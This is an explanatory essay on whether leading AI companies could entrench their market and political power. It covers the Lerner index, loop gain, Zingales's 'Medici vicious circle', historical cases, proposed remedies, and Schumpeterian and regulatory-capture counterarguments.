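# How dominant AI firms could entrench their market power, and whether that is a catastrophic risk

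## What market power is and how it can feed on itself

Market power is a firm's ability to keep its prices above cost, or its wages below the value its workers add, without losing most of its customers or staff. Nearly every business has a little of it. A kiosk beyond airport security can charge double for a sandwich because passengers would have to go back out through security to buy one elsewhere. A firm with a great deal of market power can use the extra profit to buy a young rival, pay lobbyists, fight a competition case for years or hold out against a union. If these efforts succeed, the firm faces less opposition, earns more and has more to spend on further efforts. Since at least 2023, economists and competition authorities have been asking whether the companies that build artificial intelligence are in such a cycle. Some researchers also ask whether it could lead to something much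 worse than high prices.

The usual yardstick for power over prices is the Lerner index, which the economist Abba Lerner set out in 1934. It takes the gap between price (P) and marginal cost (MC, the cost of supplying one more unit) and divides it by the price:

L = (P − MC) / P

The index is 0 when price equals marginal cost and approaches 1 as marginal cost becomes negligible relative to price. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, cites an estimate by Jan De Loecker and colleagues that the average American markup over marginal cost was 21% in 1980 and later reached 61%. With a 61% markup, a product that costs $1 to supply sells for $1.61, and the index is 0.61 / 1.61, or about 0.38. Such estimates rest on strong assumptions because company accounts do not report marginal cost.

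A high index also doesn't prove that a firm is highly profitable. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, point out that a foundation model, a large AI model that many different products can build on, costs a lot to train and little to run. A seller with such costs has to charge well above marginal cost just to recover what it spent on training.

High prices normally attract competitors, so a firm that keeps them for long is usually protected by a barrier to entry, which is anything that makes competing costlier for a newcomer than for the firms already there. For example, a second water company would have to dig up the streets and lay its own pipes next to ones the first company paid for decades ago. A network effect, where a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, can also be a barrier. Someone may prefer a new messaging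 app but stay on the old one because their family group chat is there.

Monopsony power is market power on the buying side, especially an employer's power to set wages because workers have few alternatives. In a town with one hospital, a nurse who dislikes the pay must move or change profession, so the hospital can pay less than it would if it had to compete for nurses. Regulatory capture is the process by which rules or their enforcement come to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. For example, a licensing board might refuse new taxi permits year after year, which benefits the existing cab owners.

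### Loops and loop gain

A savings account grows faster the more it holds, because the interest is a fraction of the balance and is added to it. This is a reinforcing loop, in which an advantage produces more of the same advantage. In a balancing loop, an advantage provokes forces that shrink it. For example, when a restaurant becomes popular, the queue gets longer and some diners go next door. Markets contain both kinds of loop at once. A firm that charges high prices can spend the money on lawyers to defend its position, but the same prices attract investors who see a profit in undercutting it.

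The loop gain measures which tendency is stronger. It is the size of an advantage after one turn of the loop, divided by its size before. Suppose a firm leads its nearest rival by 10 percentage points of market share. Each round, the rival copies whatever earned the firm its lead, so the firm keeps only what the loop renews. With a gain of g, the lead after n rounds is 10 × gⁿ percentage points. After five rounds, a gain of 1.2 turns the 10 points into about 25, while a gain of 0.8 leaves about 3. A modest difference in gain therefore makes one lead more than seven times the other.

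In a real market, the gain does not stay constant for long, because a firm's market share cannot pass 100% and a bigger firm may draw more attention from the authorities. A round also has no fixed length. It might be the few months between two product releases or the years between two elections.

A firm with a gain below 1 can still hold a large and lasting lead. If the firm with a gain of 0.8 earns 10 points every round by making better products, its lead climbs towards 10 / (1 − 0.8) = 50 points and stays there. If the improvements then stop, the lead shrinks to about 16 points within five rounds, whereas a self-sustaining lead would last. Until that happens, the two may be hard to tell apart from outside, so a long time in the lead is weak evidence of a self-sustaining loop.

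Most of the loops that people worry about have several links, and a loop's gain is the product of the gains of its links. In a loop that the economist Luigi Zingales described in 2017, and which Akimitsu summarises, a firm with market power has money to spend on politics and profits that give it a reason to spend it, and the influence it wins helps to protect its market position. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each point of market lead brings in $2 million of extra profit, all of it spent on politics, that each million spent wins 1.5 favourable decisions, and that each decision adds 0.3 points of lead. The weak last link brings the gain down to 2 × 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.9, so the lead slowly fades even though the first two links are strong.

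So proof that a firm earns huge profits, or that it spends lavishly on lobbying, covers only one link in the loop, which isn't enough to work out the loop's gain. A small change in a weak link can also matter a lot. If each decision returned 0.4 points instead of 0.3, the gain would be 1.2, and the lead would grow.

### Size, power and entrenchment

People arguing about big technology companies often conflate four claims: that a firm is large, that it has market power, that it keeps that power, and that it does so by disabling whatever would take the power away. Evidence for one claim often doesn't support the next.

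Size is the easiest to establish. Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026) calculate in *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, that the largest listed AI firms accounted for 21% of capital spending by listed companies in the United States in 2024, excluding finance and property trusts. But a firm can be large without having much market power. A large supermarket chain may earn thin margins because its shoppers can easily go to a competitor. A small firm can also have market power, as the only pharmacy in a remote village does over the people who live there.

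Concentration, the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market, is a better sign of market power than firm size, but it is still unreliable. According to Akimitsu, the economist Carl Shapiro has argued that concentration can rise because efficient firms are winning customers, and that national figures may not match any market in which customers actually choose. Esteban Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues found that from 1990 to 2014, concentration in American product markets rose nationally but fell locally. This can happen when a national chain opens a branch in a town that had only one shop.

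A firm may keep its market power for innocent reasons, such as continuing to make the best product. Its dominance becomes entrenched when it outlasts the advantage that first earned it. Even this can happen without any scheming, for instance when customers stay because moving their files is too much trouble.

A firm can also use its position to disable the checks on its power, by weakening rivals, competition law, organised workers or regulators, so that a better or cheaper competitor, or a public that has changed its mind, can no longer dislodge it. This conduct is the source of the concern about a loop of entrenchment in AI. Much of it is legal, and some of it looks like ordinary business. For example, a company may buy a start-up because it wants the engineers, because it fears the product, or both.

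### The AI supply chain

AI firms sell very different things, so whether any of this applies to them depends on which firms one means. The AI supply chain runs from chips through cloud computing and models to the products people use. Frost and colleagues divide it into five layers: computing power, infrastructure, data, models and applications. Economists call a supplier "upstream" of the firms that buy from it, and they call those buyers "downstream".

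Nvidia leads in the chips that train and run AI models. *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill* (Koh, 2026) names AMD and Intel as its main competitors, while Huawei and Cambricon mostly serve the Chinese market. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and *The 10 Hottest AI Chips Of 2026* (Martin, 2026) lists both alongside Nvidia as dominant providers. Koh also describes a barrier to entry. Nvidia's software toolkit, CUDA, saves programmers from writing complex functions from scratch, but a company that builds its products on CUDA ties its whole codebase to Nvidia's hardware. The company then faces a switching cost, because it must rework that code to use another maker's chip, even a cheaper or faster one.

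The chip designers have their own suppliers. TSMC of Taiwan does most of the advanced packaging that joins processor and memory into a working AI chip. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-speed memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

The infrastructure layer consists of data centres and the cloud services that rent out their computing power. Its largest companies in the third quarter of 2026 were, in order, Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and Alibaba. Haranas (2026) reports in *Cloud Market Share Q3* that two companies were new to the top ten. They were SpaceX, which had bought the AI company xAI earlier in the year, and Anthropic, which is best known for its models. The data layer is less familiar to the public. Companies in this layer, such as Scale AI and Mercor, prepare and label the material that developers use for training.

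Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Meta, the French company Mistral and Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek also build large models. OpenAI's ChatGPT leads among assistants for the general public. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* compares it with Google's Gemini, Meta AI, xAI's Grok and Anthropic's Claude.

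Several companies now appear in layer after layer, which is fairly recent. Frost and colleagues find from annual filings that listed American AI giants worked in two of the five layers on average in the early 2000s and now work in three or four. They attribute this partly to cost. Each layer needs heavy investment up front, which a large firm can spread over more customers, and a firm in several layers can use what it builds in one to cut its costs in another. Working in several layers also lets a firm bundle its products and move into a neighbouring layer faster than its rivals.

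The firms also depend on one another, often while competing. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) collected more than 13,000 public documents, starting from searches on 36 model developers, and used a language model to extract who supplies, funds, owns or regulates whom. In the resulting network, OpenAI distributes its models through Google's cloud, although Google sells competing models. Investment sometimes runs in a circle, from one company to a second, then to a third, and back to the first. Cen and colleagues consider such circles ambiguous because they can occur in a healthy industry or in one that is inflating its own value. Their map is densest around the model developers and leaves out private deals, so it can show that a dependency exists more reliably than it can rule one out.

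This kind of dependence can give a supplier power that the Lerner index does not capture. Akimitsu shows that when an input's price rises, the cost of the finished product rises in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If the input makes up 2% of the cost, a 50% price rise adds only about 1%. Gallium is an extreme case because some chips need it, but only in minute amounts. Its price hardly matters to a chipmaker, but those chips cannot be made without it. The power of a firm that controls an indispensable input therefore lies partly in its ability to refuse to supply it. When a firm uses that power to keep rivals out of a neighbouring market, economists call this foreclosure.

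### Two disputes

People who study these firms disagree about whether AI dominance entrenches itself or, in the terms above, whether the loop gain is above or below 1. Some expect leading firms to turn profits, customers' dependence and political influence into lasting protection. Others expect rivals and new technology to displace the leaders before they can entrench themselves. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 policy brief from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, supports both views in part. It finds that leadership in language models is highly contested and that developers stay among the best offers for only a few months. But it expects the risks to competition to intensify, because a few firms control the key inputs and the large firms are spreading across layers.

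The other dispute is about how bad entrenchment would be, and whether it could be catastrophic, meaning that it harms a large part of humanity. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lists market concentration under "systemic risks", with labour markets and privacy, and covers biological attacks and loss of control over AI under other headings. That classification does not settle how severe the harm could become. Vipra and Korinek see dangers in both concentration and competition. If much of the economy relies on one model, its faults affect everyone who depends on it, but a firm without close rivals may also feel less pressure to release a product before it is safe. The two disputes are separate because AI companies could stay dominant for decades and do roughly as much harm as an old national telephone monopoly, with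 high prices and slow service, which few people would call a catastrophe.

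## The case that dominant firms use their power to stay dominant

Luigi Zingales set out this view in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017), where he called the loop between profits and political influence the "Medici vicious circle", after the banking family that came to rule Florence. Families like the Medici took over self-governing Italian cities and ran them to suit their own businesses. Zingales blames the circle for Florence's decline from one of the most powerful cities in Europe to a marginal province of a foreign empire.

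Zingales does not object to market power that a firm earns by innovating and later loses. The video rental chain Blockbuster started with the idea of a bright, family-friendly shop, and its network of branches then became a barrier to entry, until customers could get films over the internet. Most firms protect their advantages by innovating, lobbying or both, and he worries about those that put much of their effort into lobbying.

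### How market power becomes political power

Economic theory had given little reason to expect such a circle. In 1972 the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz wrote that a firm has "no power of fiat", meaning that it has no more authority over anyone than two people making a bargain have over each other. Zingales thinks this is roughly right for a firm that has many competitors and whose contracts cover everything that might happen. But real contracts have gaps. Suppose a factory orders a custom-built machine. Before signing, it can choose among many manufacturers. Once work begins, nobody else wants the half-finished machine as much, and no other manufacturer could finish it as cheaply, so each side would do worse with anyone else. If the price of steel then doubles and the contract doesn't specify who pays, they have to bargain, and the side with better alternatives gets more.

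Zingales extends this reasoning from contracts to laws. No legislature can foresee every case, so judges, regulators and politicians keep having to decide who gets money that the rules did not allocate. When developers began training models on books, for example, US copyright law did not clearly say whether they had to pay the authors. A firm can profit from such gaps by influencing the decision in its favor.

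Dominance makes a firm's efforts to influence government more effective. Cash bribes are illegal and fairly rare, so much influence works through unspoken promises, such as a well-paid job for an official who leaves government. Such a promise is worth something only if the firm will still be there to keep it. Zingales notes that at the peak of the financial crisis, an offer from Citigroup was worth little because the bank might not survive, while JPMorgan Chase looked likely to last. A secure firm can therefore have influence before it spends anything.

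Citigroup had been in a better position to make offers a decade earlier. It was formed in 1998 by a merger between a bank and an insurer, which the law then prohibited. Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin worked to change the law, left office in July 1999 and joined Citigroup that October for $15 million a year, with no operating responsibility. This sequence doesn't prove that anyone made a deal, but under Zingales's theory no deal would have been necessary.

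A dominant firm also has more to lose from politics, because voters who resent its prices, or businesses with better political connections, may try to take its profits. Zingales thinks this is easiest when a firm dominates because it came first or because everyone happened to settle on it. The government can then give its profits to someone else with little loss to the economy. On this reasoning, an AI company whose customers stay mainly out of habit needs political protection more than one whose model is clearly the best.

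Firms that win enough influence, Zingales writes, "can block competitors and entrench themselves". That increases their market power, and the circle begins again.

### What decides how far the circle turns

Zingales treats the circle as a risk that depends on a country's institutions. He announces six conditions, and his list comes to six if prosecutors and courts count separately:

- **The main source of political power.** An autocrat needs the loyalty of soldiers and police, while an elected government needs broad public consent.
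- **The media market.** Companies can censor news as well as governments can, especially in small countries where a few well-connected families control the media.
- **The independence of prosecutors** from both politicians and business.
- **The independence of the courts** from the same pressures.
- **Campaign finance law.** Public funding gives the government more control over elections, while private donations give more to those with money.
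- **The dominant ideology.** Zingales argues that once American Democrats became less hostile to business, both parties could favour big companies at less political cost.

A firm also has more influence if specialists in its field have few other employers to choose from, if it can present its own interest as a noble cause, or if many people depend on its jobs, advertising or research money.

American history suggests that a country can change these conditions. In the late 19th century, railway and oil magnates bribed politicians, and legal campaign spending reached a peak relative to the size of the economy. Congress then banned corporate donations to federal candidates in 1907, strengthened antitrust (competition) law in 1914, and broke up banking and utility groups in the 1930s. Zingales stresses that this took four decades of painful effort. But it shows that a loop with a gain above 1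 can run for a long time and then reverse.

### From the East India Company to Google

His most dramatic case is the East India Company, which the English Crown founded in 1600 with a 15-year trade monopoly. When Parliament chartered a competitor, some of the company's stockholders bought enough of the rival's shares to force a merger. The company then lent the Treasury £3.2 million and got its monopoly back, supposedly for a few years. Whenever the monopoly was about to expire, the company lobbied and paid bribes to extend it. It kept most of its monopoly until 1813 and the monopoly on tea until 1833, 233 years after its founding.

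The East India Company did worse harm than charging high prices. By 1764 it effectively ruled Bengal, where it monopolised the grain trade and banned local traders from storing rice. A drought struck in 1769, and a year later the company raised its already heavy land tax. More than 10 million people, about a third of the population, starved.

The case shows that such a circle can last for centuries, but it is weak evidence of how often one does. Adam Smith, whom Zingales quotes, observed that chartered trading companies frequently failed even when they had a monopoly, so the East India Company was an exception. It also had a monopoly that the government could simply renew, and it eventually had a territory to rule. AI companies have neither, so their influence would have to work less directly.

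Zingales's modern example, Google, is closer to AI. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, concluded in a report, later leaked, that Google had unlawfully maintained its monopoly in search and search advertising. They said it had, among other things, copied content from rival websites and signed contracts that stopped web publishers from showing competitors' search results. The commissioners still voted unanimously to drop the case, while European regulators pursued theirs. Zingales wonders whether access to the White House played a part. Employees of Google and its associated companies went there 427 times between President Obama's first inauguration and October 2015, and 21 of those visits were small meetings with Obama.

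This evidence is suggestive at best. The FTC closed the case in January 2013, so nearly three years of those visits came afterwards, and commissioners can reject their staff's advice because they doubt they would win in court. A federal court found in 2024 that Google held an illegal monopoly in search, so the staff's suspicions had substance. That ruling supports the claim that Google had market power, but it doesn't establish whether political influence had protected that power.

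### The puzzle of small lobbying budgets

Zingales reports that Google spent $16 million on lobbying in 2014, or two cents for every hundred dollars of its $80 billion in revenue. If political influence is so valuable, we would expect firms to spend much more on it.

One of his explanations is that companies face weak opposition. A rule that costs each consumer a few dollars may be worth millions to one firm, and consumers rarely organise against it, so the firm can win without spending much. It needs to spend heavily only on close contests, some of which it loses. Donations may then correlate only weakly with success, even if big companies usually get what they want.

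He also compares corporate influence to the power of a Mafia boss, which nobody would measure by the bribes he pays. A successful boss rarely has to use violence because people know he could. Companies don't threaten violence, but an official who crosses them may find that nobody in business will hire him. If officials take care to avoid this, outsiders will almost never see it happen.

Low spending and an absence of visible threats would fit a firm with no influence just as well as they fit this explanation. Zingales therefore recommends looking at what companies get instead of what they pay. He points out that Congress extended copyright terms each time Disney's rights to Mickey Mouse were about to expire. But Congress has since passed no further extension, and the earliest version of Mickey Mouse entered the public domain in 2024. Researchers have also tested the link between market power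 and influence statistically, which gives firmer evidence than a list of striking cases.

### The argument applied to AI

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) find the conditions for a similar circle in the AI supply chain. They note that powerful companies lobby on taxes and labour law as well as on the rules for their own industry. They also warn that if people get much of their information through a few models, the owners of those models can influence public debate, a danger Zingales only hints at in his account of the media.

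They also explain why the common advice to wait until AI has settled down may help the leading firms. Under what is called the Collingridge dilemma, regulators at first know too little about a technology to control it well, and by the time they understand it, the companies behind it may be strong enough to block them. Narechania and Sitaraman think the industry's structure is already stable enough to regulate. Their view has held up for cloud computing, where the three companies they named as dominant still led the market in late 2026, but the lead in models has changed hands much more often.

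In *Artificial Power*, the AI Now Institute (2025), a New York research group, argues that changes of leader among model developers matter less than they seem to, because for the biggest technology firms "the house always wins". If computing power stays scarce, cloud companies profit from controlling it. If models become cheap, the advantage goes to firms that already have the customers, such as Microsoft with its office software. When a cheap model from DeepSeek alarmed investors in January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell nearly 17% in a day, but those of Amazon, Meta and Apple rose. This fits the argument, although one day's share prices are weak evidence.

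AI Now also describes how firms shift their risks onto the public. They make local governments compete to offer them tax breaks, and an electricity company may build power lines for a data centre whose owner can leave after a couple of years. The institute says the industry uses rivalry with China to win subsidies and avoid scrutiny, a good example of what Zingales meant by a noble cause. The institute's doubts in 2025 about whether AI worked well now look mistaken, but its argument about power does not rely on them, because customers have more reason to depend on a product that works.

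Free models do not necessarily loosen the large firms' hold either, because developers still need somewhere to run them. According to The Nation (2025), the Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly think tank, found that the three biggest cloud companies charge customers different amounts for the same service and make it needlessly hard to leave. Narechania and Sitaraman add that a large firm can exploit open software directly. Amazon, for instance, launched a database service based on the open-source database MongoDB that competed with MongoDB's own developers.

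The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders take the political argument furthest. In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026), they call the concentration of wealth and power in AI companies "the greatest existential risk facing society today". They worry that protests against data centres distract people from this risk, since the companies can withstand losing some of those fights and have the money to win the ones they care about. Officials in Saline, a Michigan township of 3,000 people, voted to reject a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued, and the settlement let them build it.

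### Break-up, utility rules or public provision

These critics all want competition law enforced, but few expect it to be enough. Narechania and Sitaraman point out that US courts have made many antitrust claims hard to win. For example, a company that accuses a rival of selling below cost to drive it out of the market must show that the rival could later recover its losses. Cases take years and deal with one firm at a time. Private lawsuits may not make up for this, because an AI company may hesitate to sue the firm that supplies its chips or cloud computing.

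Breaking firms up would limit their ability to use power in one layer of the supply chain against rivals in another. AI Now's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* suggests barring cloud companies from the market for foundation models, making the technology giants sell their cloud businesses, or banning chip designers from investing in AI developers. The Hepburn Act of 1906 set a precedent by stopping American railways from carrying the goods of companies in which they had a stake. A regulator can enforce such a rule fairly easily, because it only has to check whether a firm is in the forbidden business.

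The critics disagree about which parts of the AI business to separate. Narechania and Sitaraman favour separating cloud computing from models and applications, but would leave chips and cloud together for now, because designing them together may improve both. In a February 2026 issue of *The Corner Newsletter*, Open Markets objects to combining chips and cloud. It argues that Google and Amazon have shown that alternatives to Nvidia's chips are possible, but have little reason to offer them to competing cloud companies. Whether to separate the two depends on how much joint design improves the technology, and the firms that know most about this also profit from not being broken up.

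Utility-style rules would leave a company whole but restrict how it treats its customers. In *Engineering the Cloud Commons*, Open Markets argues that governments should treat the cloud as essential infrastructure, like electricity. A cloud company might have to serve everyone on equal, published terms and make switching easy, as phone companies must let customers keep their numbers. This preserves the savings from large scale, but regulators have to monitor prices and conduct constantly. Zingales's theory suggests another weakness, because he thinks powerful firms can bend complicated rules more easily than simple ones.

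Public provision of computing power and AI models would give customers an alternative to the dominant firms. Narechania and Sitaraman propose a public cloud, while Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, want public institutions to build AI models that private ones must match or beat. Their example is Apertus, a Swiss model that public researchers trained on licensed data with a public supercomputer. They concede that it "doesn't seriously compete" with the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic on performance, so for now it can put little pressure on the price of the best AI. AI Now fears that spending on "public-interest AI" will mostly enrich the existing industry. Narechania and Sitaraman see the same danger if a public research programme rents its computing power from the big cloud companies.

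People who share these concerns disagree about whether the public should own part of the companies themselves. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders's office announced a bill to give the public a 50% stake in the largest American AI companies. Schneier and Nathan Sanders object that the government would gain whenever the companies became more valuable, which would give it a reason to weaken regulation and suppress competition. The East India Company's loan to the Treasury similarly tied the state to a monopolist. In the November 2026 issue of *The Corner Newsletter*, Open Markets calls government stakes in AI companies "fundamentally unworkable".

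AI Now also disagrees with Schneier and Sanders about the technology. AI Now wants to reject the industry's pursuit of ever larger models and sees organised workers as the best defence against it. In *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) would let AI keep improving, tax the profits and steer its benefits to the public. They also favour public funding of election campaigns to weaken the link between corporate money and political influence. If Zingales is right that much of a dominant firm's influence comes from the careers it can offer, campaign reform would not reduce that part. His remedies therefore include stricter rules on moving between government and business, though he sees little hope for any remedy unless the public understands the danger.

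## The case that competition and technical change keep unseating leaders

People who doubt that AI dominance reinforces itself rarely deny that the leading firms are large and profitable. Some argue that technology companies earn their lead and lose it as soon as someone builds something better. Others accept that dominance can last but think government protection is usually the reason.

### Competition to replace the leader

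The economist Joseph Schumpeter made the classic version of the first argument in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942). He thought the competition that matters most comes from new products, new technology and new ways of organising a business, rather than from the price-cutting between sellers of the same product that textbooks of his day described. Such competition threatens an established firm's survival, whereas a price war only reduces its profits. He called the process "creative destruction". For example, a company that owns the only canal between two cities can still lose its trade to a railway. Economists now call this dynamic competition, as opposed to static competition over the price of existing products.

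On this view, a leader's high profits attract challengers, who then push those profits back down. If a leader earns $10 billion a year and a challenger has a one in ten chance of taking its place for three years, the challenger can expect to gain 0.1 × 3 × $10 billion = $3 billion, so an attempt that costs $2 billion is worth making. If the leader earned only $5 billion a year, the expected gain would be $1.5 billion and the challenger would stay away.

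By the same calculation, the argument weakens if the leader can use its position to cut the challenger's chances to one in fifty, because the expected gain then falls to $0.6 billion and nobody tries. The leader may also have more at stake than the challenger. The reading list for a lecture introduced in *Mitsuru Igami on Competition and Innovation* (Esche, 2026) includes a 1982 paper on this problem by Richard Gilbert and David Newbery. Say a monopolist earns 100, but would earn only 40 alongside a rival that also earned 40, because competition lowers their combined profit. The rival would pay at most 40 for the patent it needs to enter the market, while the monopolist would pay up to 60 to get it first. This difference disappears if the invention makes the old product worthless, since whoever owns it then takes the whole market. Schumpeter's argument is therefore stronger for radical breakthroughs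 than for gradual improvements.

His followers also distrust market shares. *Special Issue* (Schrepel and Auer, 2026), which introduces a set of articles on measuring competition, points out that digital products change every few months, so this year's share may be a poor guide to next year's. The antitrust scholar Hovenkamp (2026) adds in *Assessing Antitrust Market Power for Digital Products* that many digital services are free, and that people can switch easily or use several at once. He cites the rapid growth of TikTok, Grok and DeepSeek as evidence that dominant positions are vulnerable. A US judge reasoned similarly in November 2025 when he ruled that the FTC had not proved that Meta still had a monopoly.

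AI companies' market shares are also hard to calculate. Thomas (2026), in *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models*, considers revenue, downloads, web traffic and the number of tokens (the fragments of text that models process), and finds comparable data for the whole market hard to get. For instance, a bank that downloads a free model and runs it on its own computers adds nothing to the developer's revenue, however much it uses the model.

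Competition authorities are more concerned. In September 2026 the European Commission issued guidelines that treat some markets as "winner-takes-all", where large-scale production, network effects and switching costs tend to leave one firm dominant. In *When Are Internet Platforms "Winner Take All"?* (2026), Hovenkamp compares this idea to natural monopoly, where one firm can supply everyone more cheaply than two could, as with water pipes. He argues that most digital platforms operate in competitive markets.

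### How competitive AI looks, and to whom

*Generative AI* (2026), an assessment that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) commissioned from the consultancy RBB Economics, applies the Schumpeterian case to AI. It finds the evidence consistent with effective competition and favours vigilance over broad regulation in advance. That conclusion suits the members of CCIA, a trade body that technology companies fund and whose members have included Amazon, Google and Meta. But the OECD, which does not represent the industry, finds that the number of developers at the frontier of quality and price rose from two to eight in three years.

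CCIA puts most weight on prices. The price of a fixed level of performance fell 98%, from about $20 per million tokens when GPT-4-class models were new to roughly $0.40 by the end of 2025. Customers gained hugely, but sellers may still have a lot of market power, because their costs have been falling too. To take invented figures, if marginal cost had fallen from $10 to $0.10 over the same period, the Lerner index would have risen from 0.5 to 0.75. Without the real costs, nobody can tell whether market power rose or fell. The comparison also follows a fixed level of performance, while many customers want the best model available.

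According to CCIA, 78% of companies use at least two families of models and 59% use three or more. A company that already works with several suppliers can more easily move its business when one raises its prices, though this is harder if it uses each model for a different task, such as programming or customer service.

CCIA also reports that the three largest American developers' combined share of usage on one developer gateway fell from about 72% to 29% in the year to June 2026. Such gateways let programmers reach many companies' models through one connection, so their users are probably more willing to switch than most. Start-ups took about 63% of revenue from AI applications in 2025, up from 36% a year earlier. This is good evidence that new firms are entering the applications market, but many of them rent their models and computing power from much larger companies.

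A fairer test would look at all these things together. The economist Reiko Aoki, until recently a commissioner at Japan's competition authority, proposes such a test in *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets* (2026). She suggests a dashboard with six indices:

- market power, for which markups are the traditional measure
- entry and scaling, or whether new firms appear and manage to grow
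- innovation
- market mobility, or how often firms change places
- switching by customers
- access to strategic inputs, which in AI would include chips and data

CCIA's headline figures mostly concern entry, innovation, mobility and switching, on which AI developers do well. They are much weaker on market power and access to inputs, where those who fear entrenchment see the danger. Küsters and Kullas (2026), in *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, still consider computing power the most significant bottleneck, despite the spread of efficient open models. The OECD's *Competition in the age of AI* (2026) finds that AI-related patenting is correlated with faster growth in markups. It finds no significant increase in market power among firms that only adopt older kinds of AI.

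Aoki lets the weights on the six indices differ between technologies and over time. This is sensible, but two people could then agree on the value of every index and still disagree about whether a market is competitive. For example, someone who thinks competition depends entirely on chips will give little weight to the number of new chatbots.

### Government as the source of lasting barriers

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, combines Schumpeter's argument with a warning about government control. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he describes markets as a process of discovery, in which constant turnover reveals which ideas work. He argues that if the government owned part of the AI companies, as Senator Sanders proposes, officials would have to decide which firms and technical approaches deserved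 support, and markets would stagnate as a result.

Regulation can protect incumbents too. *The political economy of artificial intelligence*, an article on the R Street Institute's website, summarises Thierer's view that incumbents often write the rules. Lawmakers feel pressure to act on AI but lack expertise, so they turn to the companies they mean to regulate. Those companies can gain an advantage without asking for an obvious favour, simply by supporting rules that they can afford to follow and their smaller rivals cannot.

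Much of the cost of complying with a rule barely depends on a firm's size. A $2 million audit equals a fifth of the revenue of a start-up with sales of $10 million, but only 0.002% of the revenue of a company with sales of $100 billion. According to Reason's *The age of stupid—and self-serving—AI regulation is here!* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg told Congress in 2018 that a larger company like Facebook had the resources to follow more rules, which might be harder for a small company just getting started.

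Thierer (2025) warned a congressional subcommittee that more than 1,000 AI-related bills were pending across the United States, and that states might define terms such as "high risk" differently. He quoted Jennifer Pahlka, a former government technology official, as saying that "paperwork favors the powerful". He proposed that Congress override state rules on frontier models and leave oversight of those models to federal bodies. This would cut compliance costs for small firms but also give large ones a single place to lobby.

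Critics of AI licences often use the same reasoning. Americans for Prosperity's *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products* argues that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, can easily support licensing because his company is established and has billions of dollars behind it. Exempting small firms would help, but the advocacy group notes that a start-up would then have a reason to stay small enough to qualify. Chilson (2025), a former chief technologist at the FTC, told Congress that the best way to expand competition in AI was to remove old regulatory barriers and resist adding new ones.

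Some supporters of regulation share part of this worry. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) argues that AI needs rules but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design them. But a company's support for a rule does not prove that it wants to exclude rivals, since it may also think the rule is good. A rule that burdens small firms may also prevent enough harm to justify the burden.

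### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, offers a test of whether regulation helps large firms. It restricts how companies handle personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's global revenue. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied the GDPR's effect on the vendors that supply websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. Most websites use several vendors, and each one that receives visitors' data adds to the site's legal risk.

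The researchers scanned more than 27,000 popular websites 14 times between late May and early December 2018, appearing each time as a visitor from France. Software recorded which vendors' computers each site contacted. Just before the deadline, the average site used 14.5 vendors. A week after the deadline, that average had fallen by about 15%, and three quarters of the drop came within days of the deadline.

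Larger vendors lost less business than smaller ones. The researchers measured market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which sums the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and two equal firms score 50² + 50² = 5,000. Across all web vendors, the index rose 17% in the first week, from 146 to 171. In advertising it rose 25%. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and dropped only one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Among vendors other than Google and Facebook, concentration fell slightly.

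By the end of 2018, however, the number of vendors and the overall concentration were roughly back to their starting levels. Of the four largest types of vendor, only advertising, which regulators had scrutinised most, was still about 6% more concentrated than before the law. Several much smaller types, such as security and privacy compliance, were also more concentrated.

The first-week results are fairly convincing because the change was so sudden. The later results are harder to interpret. Johnson and colleagues had no good control group, since the law also affected how websites outside Europe treated European visitors, and the use of web vendors had been growing for years. Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have gone back to smaller vendors once they saw that nobody was enforcing the law. The study supports the claim that regulation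 can favour large firms, but it does not show that the advantage usually lasts or test whether the large firms had shaped the law.

Compliance costs also seem to be only part of the reason regulation can favor large firms. Websites chose which vendors to drop, and they may have kept the big ones because they trusted them to prevent legal trouble or because those vendors were better. An AI rule could have a similar effect if hospitals or banks responded by buying only from well-known developers, even if every start-up could afford to comply.

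### What the two camps still dispute

Both versions of the sceptical case include substantial concessions. Aoki finds network effects and economies of scale at every level of the AI supply chain, and she lists foreclosure among her concerns. *Winning the Next Round* (Maggiolino, 2026) considers whether merger control should stop success in one round of innovation from making the next easier to win. Maggiolino does not think authorities should try to make companies equally capable, as a basketball league does for its teams with a salary cap, because concentrating talent can speed up innovation. But she thinks they should act when that concentration weakens the rivalry to innovate.

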